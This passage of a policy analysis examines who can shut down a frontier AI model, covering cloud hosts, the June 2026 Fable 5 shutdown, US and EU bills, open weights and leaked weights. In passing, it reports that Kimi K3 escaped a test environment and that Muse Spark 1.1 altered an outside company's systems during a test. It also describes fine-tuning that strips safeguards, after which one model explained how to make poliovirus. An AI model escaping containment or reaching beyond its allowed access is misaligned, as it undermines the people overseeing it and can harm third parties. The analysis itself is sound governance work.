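Within weeks, China began discussing its own controls. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared the plans, which Reuters had reported on 7 July, with the order against Anthropic. The Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the discussions covered both closed and open-weight models.

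The draft rules that China's Ministry of Commerce published on 16 October take almost the opposite approach to Lutnick's letter. A ministry spokesperson explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but offering the same model to foreigners through an API, website or app would not. If Anthropic had been a Chinese company under these rules, it could have kept serving foreign customers from its own data centres but might have needed a licence to install Mythos 5 on a foreign customer's servers.

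The draft restricts publishing weights less than the July discussions suggested. Companies that release AI technology openly would get simplified licences, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as they apply. A temporary duty to register certain transfers took effect on 16 October, before public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to a state media-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

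The licensing system could still let Beijing object before a dangerous model leaves the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft excludes technology that companies have put into the public domain, so the system would not help with models that have already left.

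## Models resold by cloud companies

When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026, customers were also buying Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many companies prefer to buy AI this way because their cloud supplier already handles their billing and security. But resale can put a copy of the weights on machines that the developer does not run, so a shutdown may need a second company's cooperation.

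### Who runs the servers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through two services from launch day. One was Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to many labs' models. The other was Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) described as "operated by Anthropic" and for which AWS supplies only login, permissions and billing. On Bedrock, AWS operates the inference stack and keeps each lab's models in a dedicated account. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the labs cannot access these accounts. AWS is therefore the holder and host of the Bedrock copy, and Anthropic cannot shut it down itself.

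Microsoft's Foundry platform sells Claude models, but Anthropic runs them, either on its own infrastructure or on machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft itself provides the servers and interface for many other labs' models. A law that bound "the cloud company" would therefore cover the company that runs Claude on Bedrock but not Anthropic, which runs it on Foundry.

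Google's role is harder to establish. Sondre (2026), a customer, wrote in a Microsoft forum question, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, that Claude runs on Google's own infrastructure, as it does on Amazon's. The post is weak evidence, but it quotes a promise in Anthropic's documentation that no conversation data reaches Anthropic when customers use either cloud. That promise would be hard to keep if Anthropic ran the servers.

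### How the cloud copies went offline in June 2026

At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, about four hours after Anthropic received the letter, AWS posted a status notice saying that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short message every minute through Anthropic's own service. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later.

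These times do not show which copy stopped first, because AWS may have posted its notice before or after cutting off access. But the notice shows that AWS itself switched off the Bedrock copy at Anthropic's request, although the government had addressed its letter only to Anthropic.

The shutdown also affected companies that had built products on the model. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on 9 June and suspended it three days later, citing Anthropic's announcement. Copilot's other Claude models kept working. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on 9 June, but the entries for the following weeks do not mention its suspension or return. Google can stop serving another lab's model. In July it announced that requests to xAI's Grok 4.1 would fail after 20 August.

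The copies had to stop together for the shutdown to work. Anthropic tells customers they can spread their work across Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS and Anthropic's own service, and "fail over between them", which means their software switches to another service when one stops responding. If only Anthropic's own service had closed, some customers' requests would have moved to Bedrock within seconds.

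Restoring access required the same cooperation. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to restore the cloud versions "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that the Bedrock copy was responding again on 1 July.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly took his concerns to senior administration officials before the order (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). AWS had the technical means to shut down the Bedrock copy on its own, but Anthropic's own service would have kept running. A host that thinks a model is dangerous can protect people only from its own copy, so it has good reason to go to the model's author or the government as well.

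### What the author can demand of the host

The AWS notice does not show whether Anthropic had a contractual right to the shutdown or only requested it as a favour. AWS had little reason to refuse, since there was a government order and its business partner faced possible criminal penalties. If AWS had refused, Anthropic would have had to sue or threaten to withhold its next model, and neither would have shut down the Bedrock copy that evening.

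Anthropic has considerable influence over how cloud companies sell its most capable models. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required Bedrock customers to let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic also required human review, as AWS explained to customers. Under later terms, set out in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS still keeps the data for 30 days but reviews it itself, and Anthropic no longer receives it. Customers who want an exemption from retention still need Anthropic's approval. Anthropic attaches similar conditions to Fable 5.1 wherever it is offered (AWS, 2026), including on AWS GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for US government work.

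Although none of these conditions is a shutdown clause, they show that Anthropic can already dictate terms to the host's customers, so a lab in its position could probably obtain one. A smaller lab that needs Amazon's sales more than Amazon needs its model might not be able to.

The change in data sharing reduces safety. Anthropic introduced the retention rule to detect patterns of misuse that aren't visible in any single conversation. If AWS now holds the Bedrock records and Anthropic holds its own, an attacker who splits work between the two services may look harmless to both.

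### Government clouds and customers' own machines

GovCloud poses no special difficulty, because AWS runs it and can revoke access there too. Shutdown is harder on a sovereign cloud, which a company builds to keep a country's or region's data under local control. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud so that staff in the EU run it and it can keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of AWS. If a lab's model ran there, an American shutdown order might depend on European employees who doubted it was lawful. A European order would be easier to carry out there than on servers in Virginia.

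Some installations have no outside connection. In 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a system cut off from the internet, and in 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own buildings, including disconnected versions. Neither the model's developer nor the cloud company can revoke access to such a copy remotely. Someone has to contact the people on site and get them to agree to stop it.

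A supplier could keep some control over a disconnected copy by encrypting the weights and issuing a key that expires. With a 30-day key, the supplier could end the model's use by not renewing the key, although the model might run for another 30 days first. A key that expires sooner would allow a faster shutdown but make an accidental one more likely. A military customer is unlikely to accept a system that stops working if a courier delivers the new key late.

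The legal texts are weakest for copies used by government. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so an agency running a model on its own machines would have had no duty under it. The developer's duties also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would not cover an agency that uses a model internally and sells no access to it. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

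The lack of a statutory duty to stop a model is more concerning when a private customer holds the copy than when a government does, because a government can order its staff to stop its own copy. If a bank runs a lab's model in its own data centre for its employees, H.R. 9917 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no power over the bank. The lab may be a covered company because of its other business, but the bill does not make clear whether the lab must be able to stop a copy it sold and cannot reach.

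### One model and three companies

Suppose lab A spends $300 million on computing to train a model. Cloud B hosts a copy and sells access to it, as AWS does on Bedrock, and company C builds a legal research product on B's service. The three texts differ on who must be able to stop B's copy, or must stop it when told.

| | Lab A | Cloud B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if it "controls" B's copy | Probably not | No |
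| H.R. 9917 | Only for its own service | Yes, if it earns enough from the model | Only for its own product, if it earns enough |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission requests it | No | Only for its own product, in some cases |

Under SB 1047, A's duty would have depended on whether it controlled B's copy. If control means technical power, A has none because it cannot access B's account. If a right to make B act is enough, A's control depends on their contract. The bill gives some support to the second reading, because it would have required a developer's safety protocol to make compliance a condition for anyone to "train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" the model. A would therefore have had to bind B to its protocol, including the conditions for shutting the model down, and could then hardly have claimed that B's copy was outside its control.

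A could not have avoided liability by having B accept it in their contract, because the bill voided terms that shifted liability for violations to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. But if A had sold B a permanent licence and kept no right to intervene, a court might well have found that A did not control the copy. In that case, neither company would have been required to be able to shut it down, since B had not trained the model and so was not a developer.

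H.R. 9917 fits B better, since B operates the model and offers it to others, but B may fall below the bill's $500 million gross revenue threshold. Suppose customers pay B $700 million a year for the model and B passes $500 million of this on to A. B exceeds the threshold if its gross revenue is everything customers pay. Under ordinary accounting rules, however, a reseller that only arranges a sale for someone else records just its commission, here $200 million. The bill does not define gross revenue, so whether it covers B could depend on how B's accountants classify the sale.

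If A also runs its own popular service, both companies are covered, and each must be able to stop its own copies. The Secretary can order "the covered entity at issue" to act, so an order to A would not bind B. B would learn of the order from A's notice to operators but would have no duty to follow it. The Secretary could avoid this by ordering both companies to act at once.

A widely used model could also escape the bill entirely. Suppose A has no service of its own and licenses the model to three clouds, each of which earns $400 million a year from it. Customers spend $1.2 billion a year on the model, but no cloud reaches the threshold alone. A probably falls outside the bill too, because it supplies weights to the clouds and does not offer a hosted service. A licence to copy a file is not much like an API, so it probably isn't an "other similar mechanism", though the phrase leaves some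 room for doubt. Congress could close this gap by adding up every company's revenue from a model and binding every host.

C could be covered too, because the bill includes a company that operates "a system that incorporates such technology". C can close its legal product, but it cannot stop B's servers from running the model for anyone else. GitHub was in this position in June. If C earned enough to be covered, a sensible rule would require it only to cut its own connection to the model.

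In the EU, the developer is the model's provider, and a cloud company that only hosts the model is neither a provider nor a distributor of it. This mattered for Fable 5, which AWS launched on Bedrock in Stockholm as well as Virginia. If the Commission had wanted the model withdrawn, it could have asked Anthropic, which would then have had to ask AWS to stop the copy in Sweden. This process fails if the developer refuses or goes bankrupt while the cloud company keeps selling the model. The Commission could not use its model-withdrawal power against the cloud company, even though that company could close the service in minutes.

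C would be the provider of its legal product but not of A's model, and the strictest duties would apply to that product only if it were high-risk.

### Binding the owner of the computers

A different approach is to regulate whoever runs the data centre, regardless of who trained or sells the model. SB 1047 did this in a separate clause on computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes several thousand of Nvidia's newest chips. At that speed, a cluster could perform the 10^26 operations of a covered model's training run in just under twelve days.

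The operator would have had to record a customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate" models under the customer's control. This is close to a duty based on possession, but it comes from running the machines rather than holding the weights, so it would apply even if the operator could not read the encrypted files on its own disks.

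The clause applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and running a model takes far less. A server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips performs very roughly 10^17 operations per second at best. It would need about 30 years to train a covered model, but it is just large enough to hold and run Kimi K3. A customer that rented such a server to run a dangerous model would probably not have triggered the clause. The clause also would not have covered B's resale of A's model, because B, not its customers, controls that model. It would have fit a lab that rents a large cluster for training, or one that runs its own service on rented machines, as Anthropic does with some Claude models on Azure.

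The Commerce Department proposed a federal counterpart in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts belonging to particular foreign people or countries. The proposal did not require a way to stop a running model. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, which removed the basis for the reports but not for the identity checks.

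Privacy is an obvious objection to such rules. SB 1047 would have required operators to keep customers' internet addresses and to hold records for seven years in case the Attorney General requested them. Businesses already worry about who handles their data in the cloud. InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars staff from using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. But identity records are much less revealing than prompts, and few customers rent enough computing to train a covered model. The clause also let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's. The objection would be much stronger if a future law covered everyone who rents a single server to run a model.

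Keeping these records would cost little compared with a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The penalties may also have been too low to matter to the operators. A first violation could cost up to $50,000 and later ones up to $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Mistakes would do more harm, because an operator that cannot tell which of a customer's servers is running the model may have to switch them all off, including those that hold a hospital's records or process a shop's payments.

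A cloud company that rents out bare servers knows who pays the bill and how much power and network traffic the machines use, but it may not know whether they are running a language model or a weather simulation. A host that sells access to the model itself can see more, but even it cannot always reconstruct what a model has done. AWS, for example, may review Fable 5 conversations, but it keeps no prompts or outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also promises zero retention until the end of 2026 to customers that qualify for a security programme.

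This is a serious objection to making hosts decide when a model is dangerous, but it matters less if they only have to carry out orders. AWS closed Fable 5 without needing to read anyone's conversations, because it knew which model to stop and where it was running. If a model were running on rented servers, an official would first have to identify the account, and customer records would help only if the customer had given its real name.

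## Published weights: what an order to the publisher can reach

When Fable 5 had to go offline, Anthropic could ask AWS to switch off its copy because it knew AWS had one. A company that publishes its weights has no list of who holds them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for about twelve days, then published the weights in early November 2026. Suppose a month later researchers find the model can guide a beginner through an attack on a power grid, and a government orders Moonshot to shut the model down.

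### From Moonshot's servers to private copies

Moonshot could close its own service within hours. Its customers would lose access, but many could switch to another company running the same weights. A foreign government would also need Moonshot's cooperation, since the company is based in China.

The next step would be to remove the download page, which either Moonshot or Hugging Face could do. American and European authorities have far more influence over Hugging Face than over Moonshot. Removal affects only people who have not yet downloaded the file. If K3.1 Pro is about as large as the 1.56-terabyte K3, a data centre with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 20 minutes and an office with a 1-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours, so both could have copies before an order issued the morning after release.

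Other people also put copies online, and these mirrors would stay up after Moonshot's page was removed. Some would be on Hugging Face, where users upload compressed and fine-tuned versions of popular models. A site can find exact copies by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint. Moonshot might also have no right to demand removal, because a permissive licence normally lets downloaders republish the files and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent have no central site that could take a copy down.

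Companies that host the model are easier to find because they advertise. An authority could list most of them in an afternoon and order each one to stop. Moonshot has little power over them, since a host that relies on the public licence needs nothing more from Moonshot. Orders to hosts would probably achieve more than any other step, because most people who want to use a model this large cannot run it themselves.

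No order to Moonshot could reach the private copies of the weights. A bank, a university or a criminal group may have saved them without telling anyone. The size of K3.1 Pro reduces this problem a little, because far fewer people can run a model this large than can store it.

### What the legal texts would require

Of the three texts compared below, only the EU AI Act is law. The table assumes K3.1 Pro is large enough for all three to cover it.

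| Step | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Moonshot's service | Moonshot would have needed the ability | Yes, for EU customers, if the Commission requests it | Yes, if Moonshot earns enough from the model |
| Remove the download page | No | Yes, if the Commission requests it | Probably not |
| Remove mirrors | No | No duty on whoever runs the mirror | No |
| Stop other hosts | No | No | Only hosts that earn enough |
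| Stop private copies | No | Only in some high-risk systems | No |

The EU Act applies most clearly to the download page, because removing the page is a withdrawal. SB 1047's shutdown duty concerned running models, so a lab could have met it while leaving the page up. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a company to be able to cut off users' access, but someone running a downloaded copy is not using anything Moonshot operates.

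Many hosts of K3.1 Pro would probably earn too little for H.R. 9917 to cover them. Even if the bill counted a company's income from every large model, customers could leave the biggest cloud companies for smaller hosts.

The assumption that K3.1 Pro meets SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations may be wrong. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each token, a model with 104 billion active weights reaches that threshold after about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, in 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Later stages of training add to the total, but perhaps not enough to reach the threshold. The EU's power to request a withdrawal does not depend on a model's size in this way.

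American officials have one existing power that might reach the hosts of a Chinese model. Under supply-chain rules based on a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", which includes China, if the technology poses an unacceptable security risk. In 2024 the department used these rules to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. It also banned updates, which antivirus software needs constantly, but did not penalise people who kept using their existing copies.

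A ban like the one on Kaspersky's software could stop American companies from hosting K3.1 Pro. It would have less effect on private copies than the Kaspersky ban did, because weights keep working indefinitely without updates. The rules behind such bans do not apply to American open-weight models. They also rest on an emergency-powers statute that bars the government from regulating imports of "informational materials", so a host could challenge a ban in court on that ground.

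### Checks before release

An order to the publisher reaches little once the weights are public, so the main alternative is to impose duties on the developer before release, while it still has every copy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would do this. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

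Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. The regulator would decide on an open-weight model at the last point when a refusal can work. But it would have the difficult task of predicting what people might do with the weights for years afterwards, including with tools that do not exist yet.

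The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger.

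Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures, including testing, would take effect only after 18 months. This sequence is particularly unhelpful for open-weight models. A halting order is useful if officials learn of a danger before publication, but they are less likely to do so without testing. Moonshot published K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November, and at that pace it would publish several more models before testing began.

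The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

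The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats publication more carefully than H.R. 9917 does. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing weights. Releasing the weights of a model already in use can also be a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified version. If the bill had covered K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would have had to report in October, when it opened its service, and probably again in November, when it published the weights. The second report makes sense because publication removes the protections of a hosted service.

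The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A company that had spent $4 billion could publish its best model without hiring one. The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The developer of a hosted model can revisit that judgement every month and withdraw the model if its view changes, but a publisher can't recall weights that others have already downloaded.

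The July bill also included an emergency power, but it would have been weak against published weights because it applied only to frontier developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. If the model were K3.1 Pro, the Secretary could give this order to Moonshot but not to a host that had never trained a model of that size.

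The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the emergency power as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This exclusivity would protect labs from another improvised order like the one in June. But it might also stop the Commerce Department from using its supply-chain rules against hosts because of such a risk, and the emergency power would not cover hosts. The final bill should extend the emergency power to hosts or drop the exclusivity clause.

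The July text also may not cover K3.1 Pro at all, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The new regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

### Responsibility for other people's fine-tuning

Since SB 1047, open-weight developers have complained that such bills hold them responsible for what strangers do to their models. The concern is real because removing a model's safeguards can take minutes. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model, from which someone had removed the safeguards, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered.

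The July text of the FRONTIER Act supports only part of the complaint. Its measure of the computing used for a model counts fine-tuning that "the developer applies", so a stranger's fine-tuning does not create a new model for which the original developer is responsible. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that the developer's deployment will contribute to mass harm, and deployment includes offering a model for modification. A publisher would therefore have to consider, before release, that someone will probably remove the safeguards. It would be responsible for its decision to publish, much as under SB 1047, but not for each later version.

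The bill is less clear about the person who does the fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those in the original training run. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist who spends $50 fine-tuning a covered model could become a frontier developer. A court would probably reject this reading, since the hobbyist did not do most of the computing. Ball's draft statute also treats fine-tuners as developers, but it avoids the problem by imposing its main duties only on companies that spend heavily.

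Publishers often argue that a new open-weight model adds little risk because older ones can already do the same things. The July text rejects a version of this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so Moonshot could cite a textbook but not a rival's model. However, the same definition covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a publisher could argue that anything a downloadable model provides is publicly available. The drafters should choose one rule on whether information available from other models counts.

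The SAFE AI draft goes further on liability and, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits an agent that breaks into another company's network on its own, but it fits less well when a criminal fine-tunes a model to break into networks, because the model is then doing what its user intended.

Liability is hard to assign when a fine-tuned copy causes harm that nobody intended. Making the original publisher pay would expose it to claims over versions it had never seen, but victims might go uncompensated if only the modifier had to pay and had no money. A court could ask whether the unmodified model would have done the same thing, which anyone can test when the weights are public.

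### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The debate over open weights intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out and Trump administration officials discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign companies whose models "are stealing from our great companies", referring to distillation.

Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights on the grounds that published models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and let customers keep control of their data without depending on one supplier. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

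Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign, but then said that it too opposed a ban. In his headline, Masnick accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argues that American restrictions would lead developers around the world to build on Chinese models instead. Anthropic's critics can fairly point out that it sells hosted access and would gain from limits on free competitors. But this commercial motive does not make its safety concerns wrong, just as Nvidia's motive does not refute the case for competition.

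In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to revise the draft. A weak power to block releases would matter most for open-weight models, because the government could not shut them down after release.

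MacCarthy calls a ban on all open-weight models "a terrible idea," but he wants them to face the same safety tests as closed models and wants any model that fails to be banned. The administration's voluntary review apparently exempts open models, which he considers unjustified because they can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Researchers found that the open model Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

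The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop only law-abiding companies, since everyone else could download the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that people still have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He compares the ban to gun control, which he says improves public safety even though some people evade it.

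His reply works well for a model the size of K3.1 Pro, because few people can run it without renting servers. It works less well for small models, or against people who downloaded the weights before the ban. It also depends on a law that binds hosts and download sites, and none of the laws and bills above clearly does that. MacCarthy concedes that offshore servers are the main weakness. He proposes cooperation with China, and would let companies sell models in the United States only if they followed U.S. safety rules.

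He is less convincing when he plays down the difference between open and closed models because fine-tuning can remove safeguards from both. A lab that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data, test the result and close the customer's account, but Moonshot can do none of this for a copy of its model on someone else's server.

### Publishing weights as speech

In the United States, a law that stops a company from publishing weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that prevents speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a restraint.

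Whether weights count as speech is an open question. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

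Weights seem less like speech than source code does, because people write and read source code, while nobody writes a model's weights by hand or learns an idea by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. But researchers study weights to understand how models work, and the Supreme Court has treated sharing data as speech in other settings. A court could also accept that weights are speech and still uphold an order against posting them. An appeals court did this for a DVD-unlocking program in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), because the order was aimed at what the program did. This seems the most likely approach to weights, since the government's concern would be what the model can do on a computer.

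Even under that approach, a law's details would matter. The MONITOR Act would be the most open to challenge of the three bills because it would require permission in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that prompt review by a judge must be available. If a court applied those rules to weights, an approval process that took a year would probably fail. A power to block a particular release after a finding of danger would be easier to defend.

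Moonshot would be poorly placed to make these arguments, since the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Hugging Face and American users could make them instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist mail before the post office would deliver it, which suggests that Americans have some right to receive foreign material.

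The government's best precedent for a prior restraint also shows the practical limit of one. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. An order against one publisher of weights would fail in the same way once someone else hosted a copy.

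An order to a host raises fewer of these problems. It would stop a company from selling a service that runs the model on its machines, but anyone could still publish, study and discuss the weights. A host's customers might claim a right to receive the model's answers, but courts would be less likely to treat the order as a ban on publishing. An order to hosts is therefore probably more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than an order to publishers, and more useful once the weights are public.

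### What publishers do on their own

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. The Next Web reported in October that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still far above the previous model's 33 percent. The removal probably lowered the score only slightly because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one, and Moonshot did not want to remove that skill.

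If dangerous information is removed from a model's training data, a user cannot recover it by switching off a safeguard, as they might if the model had only been taught to refuse requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering information relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, since dangerous biological facts are easier to separate from the rest of a model's abilities. Filtering is also voluntary, so another developer could still publish an unfiltered model.

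Moonshot also opened its service twelve days before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, so it could have watched how people used the model and called off the release. This precaution may have been accidental, as Moonshot may simply have wanted a head start on other hosts. Twelve days is short, but a law could require a longer gap, perhaps 60 days, and make the developer report serious misuse to a regulator during it. A stop order would still work in that period, because no one outside the developer's control would have a copy.

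## Leaked and stolen weights

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them if an employee, a customer or a hacker copies the file. The developer is then in much the same position as Moonshot after it published K3.1 Pro, except that it may not know a copy exists.

### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models through BitTorrent. CyberScoop reported that someone also used Meta's project page on GitHub to ask the company to add the link there.

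People soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, which had some effect on websites. GitHub, for example, removed a popular project that offered a script for downloading the files. But Meta had no site to write to about the copies on BitTorrent. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had released free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. That model has 7 billion weights, which take up about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. Many more people could therefore run it than could run a model the size of K3.1 Pro.

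Faster action might not have helped. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it elsewhere.

Neither leak is known to have led to a disaster. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and use it commercially, which left little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first model.

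### Mistral's "miqu", 2024

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and links to it appeared on 4chan. In early tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the best open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately.

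Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the file, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported. It was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a company recognise its own copy, which can help trace a leak but does not stop the model from running.

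Mensch commented on the file's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the file. This was sensible for an old model that was winning the company good publicity, but it shows that an author may not want to use its remedies.

LLaMA and miqu both seem to have leaked through people or organisations that had the weights with the developer's permission. Every researcher, customer or cloud company with a copy can leak it, so a lab that keeps its weights only on its own machines has a lower risk of leaks, even if its security is no better than its customers'.

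### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

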